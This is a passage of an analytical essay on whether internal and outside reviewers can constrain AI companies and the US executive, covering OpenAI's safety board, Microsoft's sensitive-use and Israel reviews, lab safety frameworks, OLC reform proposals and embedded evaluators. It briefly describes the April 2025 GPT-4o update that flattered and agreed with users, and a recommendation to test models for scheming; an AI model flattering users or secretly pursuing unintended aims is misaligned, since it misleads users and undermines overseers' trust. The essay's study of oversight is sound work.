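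In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reported that most of the departing workers had reviewed projects for privacy risks and "integrity" risks, which is Meta's term for problems such as violent content and false information. People would still review products with high or new risks.

By March 2026 the automated system was in general use. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and that AI does a first pass on most of them. The system checks proposals against the relevant laws and scans code while engineers are still writing it. If it works, it could catch problems earlier than a committee that meets just before launch. Protti calls the results "clear", but gives no error rate or count of launches that the new process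 stopped or changed.

Products for users in the European Union may get more human scrutiny. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data there. Europe also has stricter laws on online platforms, so Meta seems to have kept more of the old process where outsiders were more likely to check it.

### The safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft

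OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. It was a safety body rather than a legal one, and it could hold up a release only if the companies brought the model to it.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early GPT-4, before the board had evaluated the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used an OpenAI model there. It then acknowledged a small test without prior review and said the board had approved it later.

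Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, brought up the same test when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. She did not think the model was very dangerous, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She worried about precedent, because she wanted OpenAI to have processes "we know are being followed reliably" before the technology became more powerful. The test supports her worry, since the board could not constrain a release it did not know about, and an approval after the fact mostly made the test easier to defend.

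Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also gave sworn video testimony at the trial about a later model. She said the chief executive, Sam Altman, had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and testified that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). To be safe, she made sure the model went to the board.

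The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, while questioning an expert witness, assumed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. The lawyer's assumption is not evidence, and Murati's sworn account contradicts the claim that no review took place.

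Murati's account has less support than the coverage might suggest. Futurism's *Under Oath* repeats her testimony without adding a second witness. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had made the same allegation in a 2023 memo to the board of directors, but he testified that he got it from Murati and had not asked Kwon. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes how she supplied much of the material against Altman in his brief dismissal that year, then backed his return. She called her criticism "completely management related". Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, though Murati testified that his statement was untrue.

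If Murati is right, Altman invoked a legal opinion the lawyers had never given. A general counsel's name can evidently lend authority to a decision even when the general counsel has approved nothing. Murati countered the claim by asking Kwon directly. Few employees could have done that, since most don't have direct access to the general counsel and would hesitate to check up on their chief executive.

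The board may have improved with practice. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). Toner also compared building AI models to alchemy, because nobody had a settled way to test whether one was safe. Even a reviewer with a veto needs a way to tell which models to stop.

### Sales that Microsoft turned down

Microsoft also runs one of the older review programmes in the industry. Its employees have to report a proposed use of AI as "sensitive" if it could do any of the following:

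- affect somebody's legal position or chances in life, for example by deciding who gets a loan;
- cause physical or psychological injury;
- threaten human rights.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI then reviews the case. Its staff, who include lawyers, engineers and policy specialists, can attach conditions or advise against a sale. Executives decide the hardest cases. The company's 2024 transparency report counted about 900 submissions since 2019, roughly 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70 per cent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. Microsoft did not say how many of the 900 it had refused.

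Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the best-known refusals in a talk at Stanford in April 2019. A California police force had wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and on their body cameras, to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft refused because it had trained its software mostly on pictures of white men, so the police would have wrongly held more women and people from minorities. It also declined to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the campaign group Freedom House did not rate as free. But it agreed to supply facial recognition to an American prison because it judged that setting limited enough.

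These cases are good evidence of constraint, because a buyer wanted the product and apparently no law forbade the sale. They also went beyond legal review, since Smith objected to the police contract over error rates. But Smith chose these examples himself while he was asking legislators to regulate facial recognition, and giving up the two contracts gave Microsoft a good argument that it could be trusted to help write the rules.

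Later restrictions are easier to check because customers could see them. In June 2020 Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police forces until a national law governed it. Two years later it withdrew features that were supposed to infer people's emotions, age or gender from their faces, and required new customers to apply for access to its other facial recognition tools. Withdrawing some features and restricting access to others is hard to see as legitimation alone, although by then emotion recognition had a poor scientific reputation and probably wasn't worth much.

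### Microsoft's two reviews of its work for Israel

Microsoft reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. It began the first review after employee protests and news reports early that year that the military was making heavy use of its cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm. In May it announced that it had found no evidence that anybody had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

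On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in Europe. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off certain storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

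| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | Employees' protests and early news reports | The Guardian's report on stored phone calls |
| Reviewers | Microsoft staff and an outside firm | Covington & Burling, with technical help |
| Main question | Did anyone use the technology to harm people in Gaza? | Did the unit use it for mass surveillance of civilians? |
| Result | No evidence of harm or a breach | Microsoft withdrew some services |

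The reviewers do not seem to have looked at the stored calls either time. Smith said that Microsoft had respected the customer's privacy and relied on its own business records, such as accounts, emails and contracts. Those records existed before the Guardian's report. The second team knew which unit, which country's servers and which kind of use to look for, and the first apparently did not. The Guardian also reported that Microsoft executives suspected some staff in Israel had not been fully open during the first review. If so, the reviewers had depended on people with a reason to protect the contract.

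The first review worked as legitimation for about three months, because Microsoft could cite it to answer critics while the service continued. The second constrained Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but it is much less clear whether it constrained Unit 8200. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article, apparently to another American cloud company. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military.

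In the second review, the reviewers could enforce the company's terms of service, which banned mass surveillance of civilians, so they did not have to decide whether Israeli law allowed the storage. Under an "any lawful use" clause like the one the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, they would have had much weaker grounds for stopping the storage.

### Who decides whether to release a model

Each company's most powerful models now go through a separate review under its safety framework. The reviewers are mostly technical staff, who test whether a model could, for instance, help somebody build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The table covers versions of the frameworks that the three companies published in 2025.

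| Framework | Who assesses the model | Who decides | Who can reverse a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April | Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | The chief executive or a delegate | The board of directors |
| Anthropic, May | Technical teams, with internal critics | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Nobody named, though the board hears of the decision first |
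| Google DeepMind, September | Safety and evaluation staff | A corporate governance body that the framework does not name | Nobody named |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. In a letter to Altman, the Democratic legislators Warren and Trahan cited a May 2024 company statement that described the same advisory role. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive can accept a risk that the group would not. The board's safety and security committee, run by outside directors, can review that decision, and OpenAI says the committee can delay a launch. There is no publicly known case of the committee stopping a release or of a chief executive formally overruling the group.

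In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, although some expert testers thought the new version "felt" slightly off. It went ahead because ordinary measurements looked good and users in a trial liked the update. The testers were easy to overrule because they had no measurements to support their doubts. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them to an absurd degree, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its account of the mistake, the company called the release the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

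The reviewers may also have too little time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A reviewer who gets the model a week before a scheduled launch can still object, but would in practice have to be very sure of the objection to raise it.

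At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer is the executive responsible for ensuring that the company follows its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, held the post when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards than it had for any earlier model. Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had revised the policy so that its strongest security measures at that level of safeguards no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with privileged access trying to steal the model. The change may have been a sensible correction, but it also shows that a written requirement can do little to constrain a company that is able to revise it before having to meet it.

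In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy more thoroughly. It dropped its earlier promise to hold back development unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that one company's pause would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly. These arguments about competition are fair, but they mean that a safety reviewer's refusal now depends partly on what other companies do. California's SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework in this way if it publishes the change.

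Google DeepMind's framework is the hardest to assess from outside. It requires a governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a danger threshold becomes generally available. An earlier version named several councils that might make this decision. But the framework doesn't specify whether Google's chief executive can overrule them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the governance body can block a release or whether its approval is a formality.

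All three frameworks cover public release in more detail than the company's own use of a model. A developer's engineers may work with a powerful model for months before customers see it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote that governance of such internal deployment "appears absent", though they noted that there was no public evidence either way on whether companies use these models with little scrutiny. They recommended a dedicated board to oversee internal use. They also recommended testing a model for "scheming" (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before anyone in the company relies on it.

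### Releases that developers delayed or limited

Developers have held models back several times. The record is thinner on who asked them to.

| Model | What the developer did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Released it in stages over nine months | Possible misuse, such as mass-produced fake news |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | Gave it to selected testers in May and to paying subscribers in August | More safety evaluation |
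| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Postponed it in July and released it in August | More safety tests |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Gave access only to selected organisations in April | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it can't recall files that thousands of people have already copied. Altman gave this as a reason for delaying the release of OpenAI's open-weight model. The delay lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI used the time to test how dangerous the model became when its researchers trained it for harmful tasks.

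Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model was the most expensive for the company, since many customers would have paid for the model. Anthropic gave it to software and security companies so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The company also wrote that its safety policy had not required the restriction, so an outsider can't credit the decision to a reviewer with the power to refuse. Anthropic's leaders chose to hold back a model that the policy allowed them to release, and they are free to decide differently next time.

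A delay for safety tests can look the same from outside as a delay for other reasons. A model may be late because it is slow or too expensive to run, and "more safety testing" is a respectable explanation for that too. Restraint can also be good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking this kind of publicity with GPT-2, and when OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. None of this shows that the safety reasons were false. Establishing that a review caused a delay would require the reviewers' reports and the launch date the company had planned before it read them.

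### Which cases the public hears about

Nearly all these cases became public in one of two ways. Leaks, lawsuits and former employees exposed the chatbot rules, the Indian test and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Companies themselves announced the refused sales and the delayed models. Journalists look for failures and companies advertise restraint, so neither has much reason to report the ordinary case in which a reviewer asks for a small change and the company makes it.

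The known cases are a tiny fraction of the total. If Microsoft had described ten of its roughly 900 sensitive-use cases in detail, the public would have details of about 1 per cent of them. For Meta, with tens of thousands of reviews a year, the share must be far smaller. The two biases run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

A made-up example shows how little such a record can reveal. Suppose that at each of two companies, product teams propose 60 dangerous products over several years. The strict company's reviewers stop 50 and approve 10, while the lax company's stop 10 and approve 50. Each company publicises three refusals. Journalists discover half of the strict company's bad approvals, because its staff talk to the press, and a tenth of the lax company's. Both companies then have a public record of three refusals and five bad approvals.

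| Company | Dangerous products stopped | Dangerous products approved | Refusals made public | Bad approvals made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Lax | 10 | 50 | 3 | 5 |

Both companies now have the same public record of three successes and five failures, although one let through five times as many dangerous products as the other. Counting scandals or success stories would not distinguish them.

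The record is also unfair to companies that have internal reviewers and keep written records, because a developer with no safety board can't be questioned in court about bypassing one. New Mexico could obtain the objections of Meta's child-safety staff because Meta employed such staff and they put their concerns in messages. OpenAI faced awkward questions about a safety board because it had one. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

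## Proposals to make a refusal hold

Mira Murati could protect a safety review at OpenAI because she was senior enough to ask Jason Kwon what the lawyers had really said. James Comey's refusal changed the surveillance programme because President Bush needed him to stay. Most reviewers have neither advantage. Reformers have proposed ways to make an ordinary reviewer harder to dismiss, bypass or keep quiet, though few of these proposals would give anyone a veto.

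### A tribunal inside the executive branch

Ackerman proposes a Supreme Executive Tribunal to end OLC's dependence on the White House. OLC and a smaller White House counsel's office would still advise the president day to day, but they would have to be ready to defend their advice before the tribunal. Its rulings would normally settle the law for civilian officials and the armed forces, so a president could no longer escape an unwelcome answer by asking another lawyer.

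The Senate would confirm several judges, so that the law would not depend on one person's courage. White House staff could not phone them. OLC would file briefs and argue in a hearing like any other party, and Congress could argue the other side if enough of its members thought the president was breaking a statute.

Having several judges helps only if each is more likely to resist than to give way. Suppose each would give way to a determined president 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least two of three judges would then give way about 22 per cent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). But if the president has filled the tribunal with loyalists who each give way 60 per cent of the time, a majority would do so about 65 per cent of the time, more often than a single loyalist would. The main protection against capture is therefore the Senate, which the president's own party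 may control.

Morrison doubts that Congress can give such a tribunal power to bind a president. Ackerman concedes that a president could defy it, but he thinks defiance would be risky because officials who follow presidential orders could not count on their usual immunity after the tribunal had ruled against the president. An adverse ruling would deny future interrogators the sense of safety that OLC's approval gave the CIA's interrogators.

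Morrison also thinks the plan would disrupt too much that works. Delay is probably a bigger problem, since judges can't hear both sides in time to rule on a strike planned for the same night. They could still rule on a long campaign of strikes. The boat strikes had gone on for more than a year by late 2026, so even a tribunal that took six months would have decided in time to affect many of them.

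### Tenure and access to the board

An easier reform would protect reviewers at the existing Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) by giving nearly all its posts to career lawyers, as was the practice until the Carter years. The solicitor general's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, was still staffed this way when Ackerman wrote in 2011. A president could make this change without a new statute, but the next president could undo it.

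Congress could try to make the protection permanent by forbidding dismissal without good cause. But in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and OLC's head would be even harder to protect because he or she advises the president directly. A reviewer who can't be dismissed may also keep misreading the law for years.

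Congress has given a milder protection to inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. The president may dismiss them but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen without notice. A federal judge found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate those who sued, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again. A similar rule for judge advocates would have required Hegseth to explain his dismissals to Congress but would not have prevented them.

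The usual proposal for companies is to have the compliance officer report directly to the board. She would meet the directors without the chief executive present, and only they could dismiss her or cut her pay. American sentencing rules already encourage direct reporting. A company usually loses credit for its compliance programme if a senior executive took part in the crime. Since 2010 it has been able to keep the credit if the head of compliance reports directly to the board, the programme caught the crime before outsiders did, the company reported it promptly and no compliance officer was involved.

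Managers may stop confiding in an officer who can go over their heads, and directors who meet a few times a year will understand only part of what she tells them. A direct line to the board also helps only if people use it. At General Motors, the lawyers who knew about the ignition switch told neither the general counsel nor the board. A Delaware judge has since given senior staff a reason to speak, holding in a 2023 case about McDonald's that a company's officers, as well as its directors, can be liable if they ignore serious warning signs in bad faith.

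### Publication and notice to Congress

Morrison proposes publishing more OLC opinions, and sooner, to discourage bad ones. He expects other lawyers to attack extravagant claims, which would hurt the authors' careers and make later authors more careful. Ackerman also favours publication but expects less from it, because many of the people who follow OLC closely used to work there and share its broad view of presidential power.

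His example is OLC's opinion approving the start of the Libya campaign. The office signed it in April 2011 and published it within a week. Within hours, Goldsmith, a former head of OLC, accepted its basic premises. A week later Michael Glennon, a law professor who had once worked for the Senate, called it "not an opinion at all but a brief". Because respected scholars disagreed about the opinion, the lawyers who wrote it had little to fear for their reputations.

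Compulsory publication may also drive sponsors away. Suppose OLC reviews 100 doubtful plans in secret and stops 20, and that publication would make its lawyers strict enough to stop 30 per cent. If sponsors then took a third of their plans elsewhere, OLC would stop about 20 of the remaining 67, and the public would be no better protected. Hathaway thinks forced releases have already reduced requests to OLC, and expects the Lawyers Group to write down even less if Congress demands its papers.

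She would instead let congressional committees demand an explanation written for them. The leaders of a committee on defence, intelligence or foreign affairs would ask the president a precise legal question, and the president would have fifteen days to reply. The reply would have to be fit to publish, with any secrets in an appendix, and the chief lawyer of each agency involved would have to sign it. Lawyers who knew they might have to sign would have a reason to raise doubts early, which colleagues might otherwise resent as holding up agreement.

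The intelligence committees can already ask for the legal basis of intelligence activities, but that rule covers only existing material, which officials may call privileged, and it excludes covert action. Hathaway would apply the new duty to any use of force, whichever agency carried it out, so that a president could not avoid questions by moving an operation from the military to the CIA. Covert operations would remain a difficult case because a public explanation would reveal them.

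Officials could still send Congress a polished defence that left out their doubts. The larger weakness is that a committee has to ask for an account, and if the president's party controls the committee, its leaders may prefer not to know. But one willing committee could have obtained a signed account of the boat strikes in about two weeks, while the groups that sued for OLC's opinion were still waiting after a year.

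### Making counsel argue both sides

Pearlstein's *Lawyering the Presidency* addresses a different problem, that officials may never hear a respectable legal argument for restraint. A lawyer who sees her job as helping the president won't offer one, and a lawyer who gives only her best view will leave it out whenever she finds the permissive reading slightly stronger. Pearlstein therefore proposes that on unsettled questions lawyers give their own judgment along with the best case for and against the proposed action. Every office that advises the president would follow the same rule, to discourage officials from shopping for easier advice.

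This would help officials who already have doubts and, like some of those Pearlstein surveyed, want a legal reason not to act. It would do much less to restrain a president who has made up his mind, since he would also receive the strongest argument for going ahead.

One objection is that officials have no time for rival memos, and a general asking whether he may launch nuclear weapons needs a yes or a no. Pearlstein replies that counsel should answer plainly when the law is clear. Senior officials told her they were used to uncertainty when it was not. One, who said he was never in the White House situation room without a lawyer, recalled "almost always working" where the law was unsettled. He wanted to know whether he could defend his decision afterwards, and he could judge that better if he had heard the other side.

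Leaks are a harder problem. If a president bombs a country and a newspaper prints his lawyer's strongest argument that the bombing was illegal, the next lawyer will write a weaker argument. Pearlstein acknowledges this incentive. Counsel could present the opposing case orally, but nobody could later check whether she had presented it well.

She would also teach new officials the basics of constitutional and international law, just as the government already teaches them ethics rules. When she checked, none of the five leading American graduate programmes in international affairs required even an introductory course in international law. Officials with basic legal training might at least notice when a lawyer's advice was extreme.

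### A legal office for Congress

OLC's readings of presidential power accumulate partly because no comparable office contradicts them. A former OLC lawyer told Hathaway that the office prefers not to publish findings that a proposed act is unconstitutional, so its published national security opinions all approve what the president wanted. Hathaway proposes giving Congress its own OLC, with lawyers cleared to see secret programmes. It would publish opinions on disputes between the branches, and the leaders of the two chambers would jointly appoint its head to a ten-year term.

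An obvious risk is that the party controlling Congress would capture the office. Hathaway replies that Congress already has respected non-partisan staff at the Congressional Research Service and at the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a fifteen-year term. Long terms have protected officials less than she hoped. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the research service, more than a year before her ten-year term ended. But the president appoints the librarian, whereas he would have no part in choosing the new office's head under Hathaway's plan.

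Congress nearly created a joint legal office in 1978. House negotiators objected that the two chambers had different interests, and only the Senate got a new counsel. The same disagreement could keep a joint office from taking a position on the most important questions.

A president would not have to obey its opinions either, but they would make it harder for him to present a question as settled and would give reporters and judges a worked-out opposing argument. Hathaway also proposes that either chamber authorise a committee to sue, so that disputes reach court. Federal appeals judges in Washington had recently let the House sue over a subpoena and over money for a border wall, though a suit to stop a war would go much further. She admits that judges who reach the merits often side with the president, and that all but two of the justices then on the Supreme Court had worked in the executive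 branch.

### Outside reviews of AI safety frameworks

AI developers could also bring in a reviewer who does not work for the sponsor. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an outside firm might check whether a developer follows its own published rules. They compare six kinds of reviewer, which could also work together. The four largest accounting firms know how to run such a review but know little about advanced AI, while the reverse is true of specialist model testers such as METR and Apollo Research. A law firm could keep its findings privileged, which may appeal to the company but would prevent outsiders from seeing them.

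Companies could choose among three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI testers | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| What it sees | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal reports and interviews with staff | Also daily operations, models and monitoring systems |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A public summary, with details for selected outsiders |
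| If the company fails | Nothing has to wait | Certain actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| How often | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would mostly legitimate the technology. The company could announce that a famous firm had reviewed it, even if the firm had seen little more than documents about how the company planned to govern itself. The other two packages could constrain the technology, because a failed review would hold up work.

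The reviewer first has to turn the framework into measurable criteria. Suppose the company has promised to keep its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after release. The reviewer might check whether two named employees monitor it and whether staff reconsider the possible threats every quarter, marking each item yes or no. These items are easier to verify than the original promise, but a company could pass all of them with a safety case that was wrong, which is the danger Krawiec saw in compliance programmes generally.

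A vague framework makes the problem worse. If it says only that the company "may" consult outside experts, the company doesn't violate it by consulting no one. Homewood and colleagues would replace such wording with conditions that trigger a specific step. They also distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would keep people safe if the company followed it perfectly. A developer that follows weak rules can honestly pass a compliance review even though its framework is inadequate.

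The company also chooses the reviewer and usually pays the bill, so a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Employees may hold back too, because they fear their managers or because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous interviews and reviewers who sell the company nothing else. More access also creates more chances for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found outside firms had caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

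### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have begun to try closer scrutiny by outside evaluators who work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers, because a company may use a model internally long before release. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

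Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had started to receive this access. The six staff have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

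A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and to remove confidential information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms and states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
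|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within agreed limits | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No company veto; some compulsory redactions | Public reports; may explain the limits on its work | Keeps editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
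| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because internal use was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside the company. Transluce may, however, report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment and will send its full findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because OpenAI says that committee can delay a launch, Transluce comes closer to having a veto than any of the other assessors.

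In two cases, METR affected what the public could learn about Anthropic's work, but neither case shows it changing a decision about a model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's latest risk report and expected the company to revise the public version along the lines set out in the review. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

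Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement can't work as a check at all, because METR is too small, its staff are too close to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed its social ties to some employees of AI labs and the research centre it shares with them. The bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators answer to a government agency, and the banks they work inside can't remove them.

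The objection about authority is the strongest, and better access won't answer it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A developer could answer the objection by promising, in its safety framework, to hold a release for a fixed time whenever an evaluator objects, to give the board time to decide. California's SB 53 would then make it unlawful for a large developer to ignore the promise, but the developer could still withdraw it openly.

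### Protecting staff who report a bypassed review

Employees are more likely than evaluators on a six-week visit to learn that a manager skipped a review. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Skipping a review that the company's published framework requires is a violation, so these employees are protected if they report it. California's general whistleblower law also covers other employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

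Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through their anonymous internal channel, and must tell officers and directors about these reports every quarter. This gives a junior engineer some of the access to the board that reformers want for compliance officers. An engineer who hears that "legal has cleared it" could use the channel to ask for the written clearance.

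Reviews that no published framework requires are less well protected. An employee worried about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India could have reported a breach of company procedure, but perhaps not of the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's disclosure about that test. He had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI dropped this condition for keeping shares after journalists reported it.

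Companies object that protected reports can spread trade secrets and false alarms. Sending the reports to officials first, as SB 53 does, limits that risk. A bigger problem for employees is that the protection mostly helps only after the damage is done. In a safety team of eight, a manager can often guess who made an anonymous report, and an employee who loses her job has to sue while the model is already on sale. Privilege restricts in-house lawyers even more, though at publicly traded companies federal rules sometimes let them tell the securities regulator about a serious violation without the company's consent.
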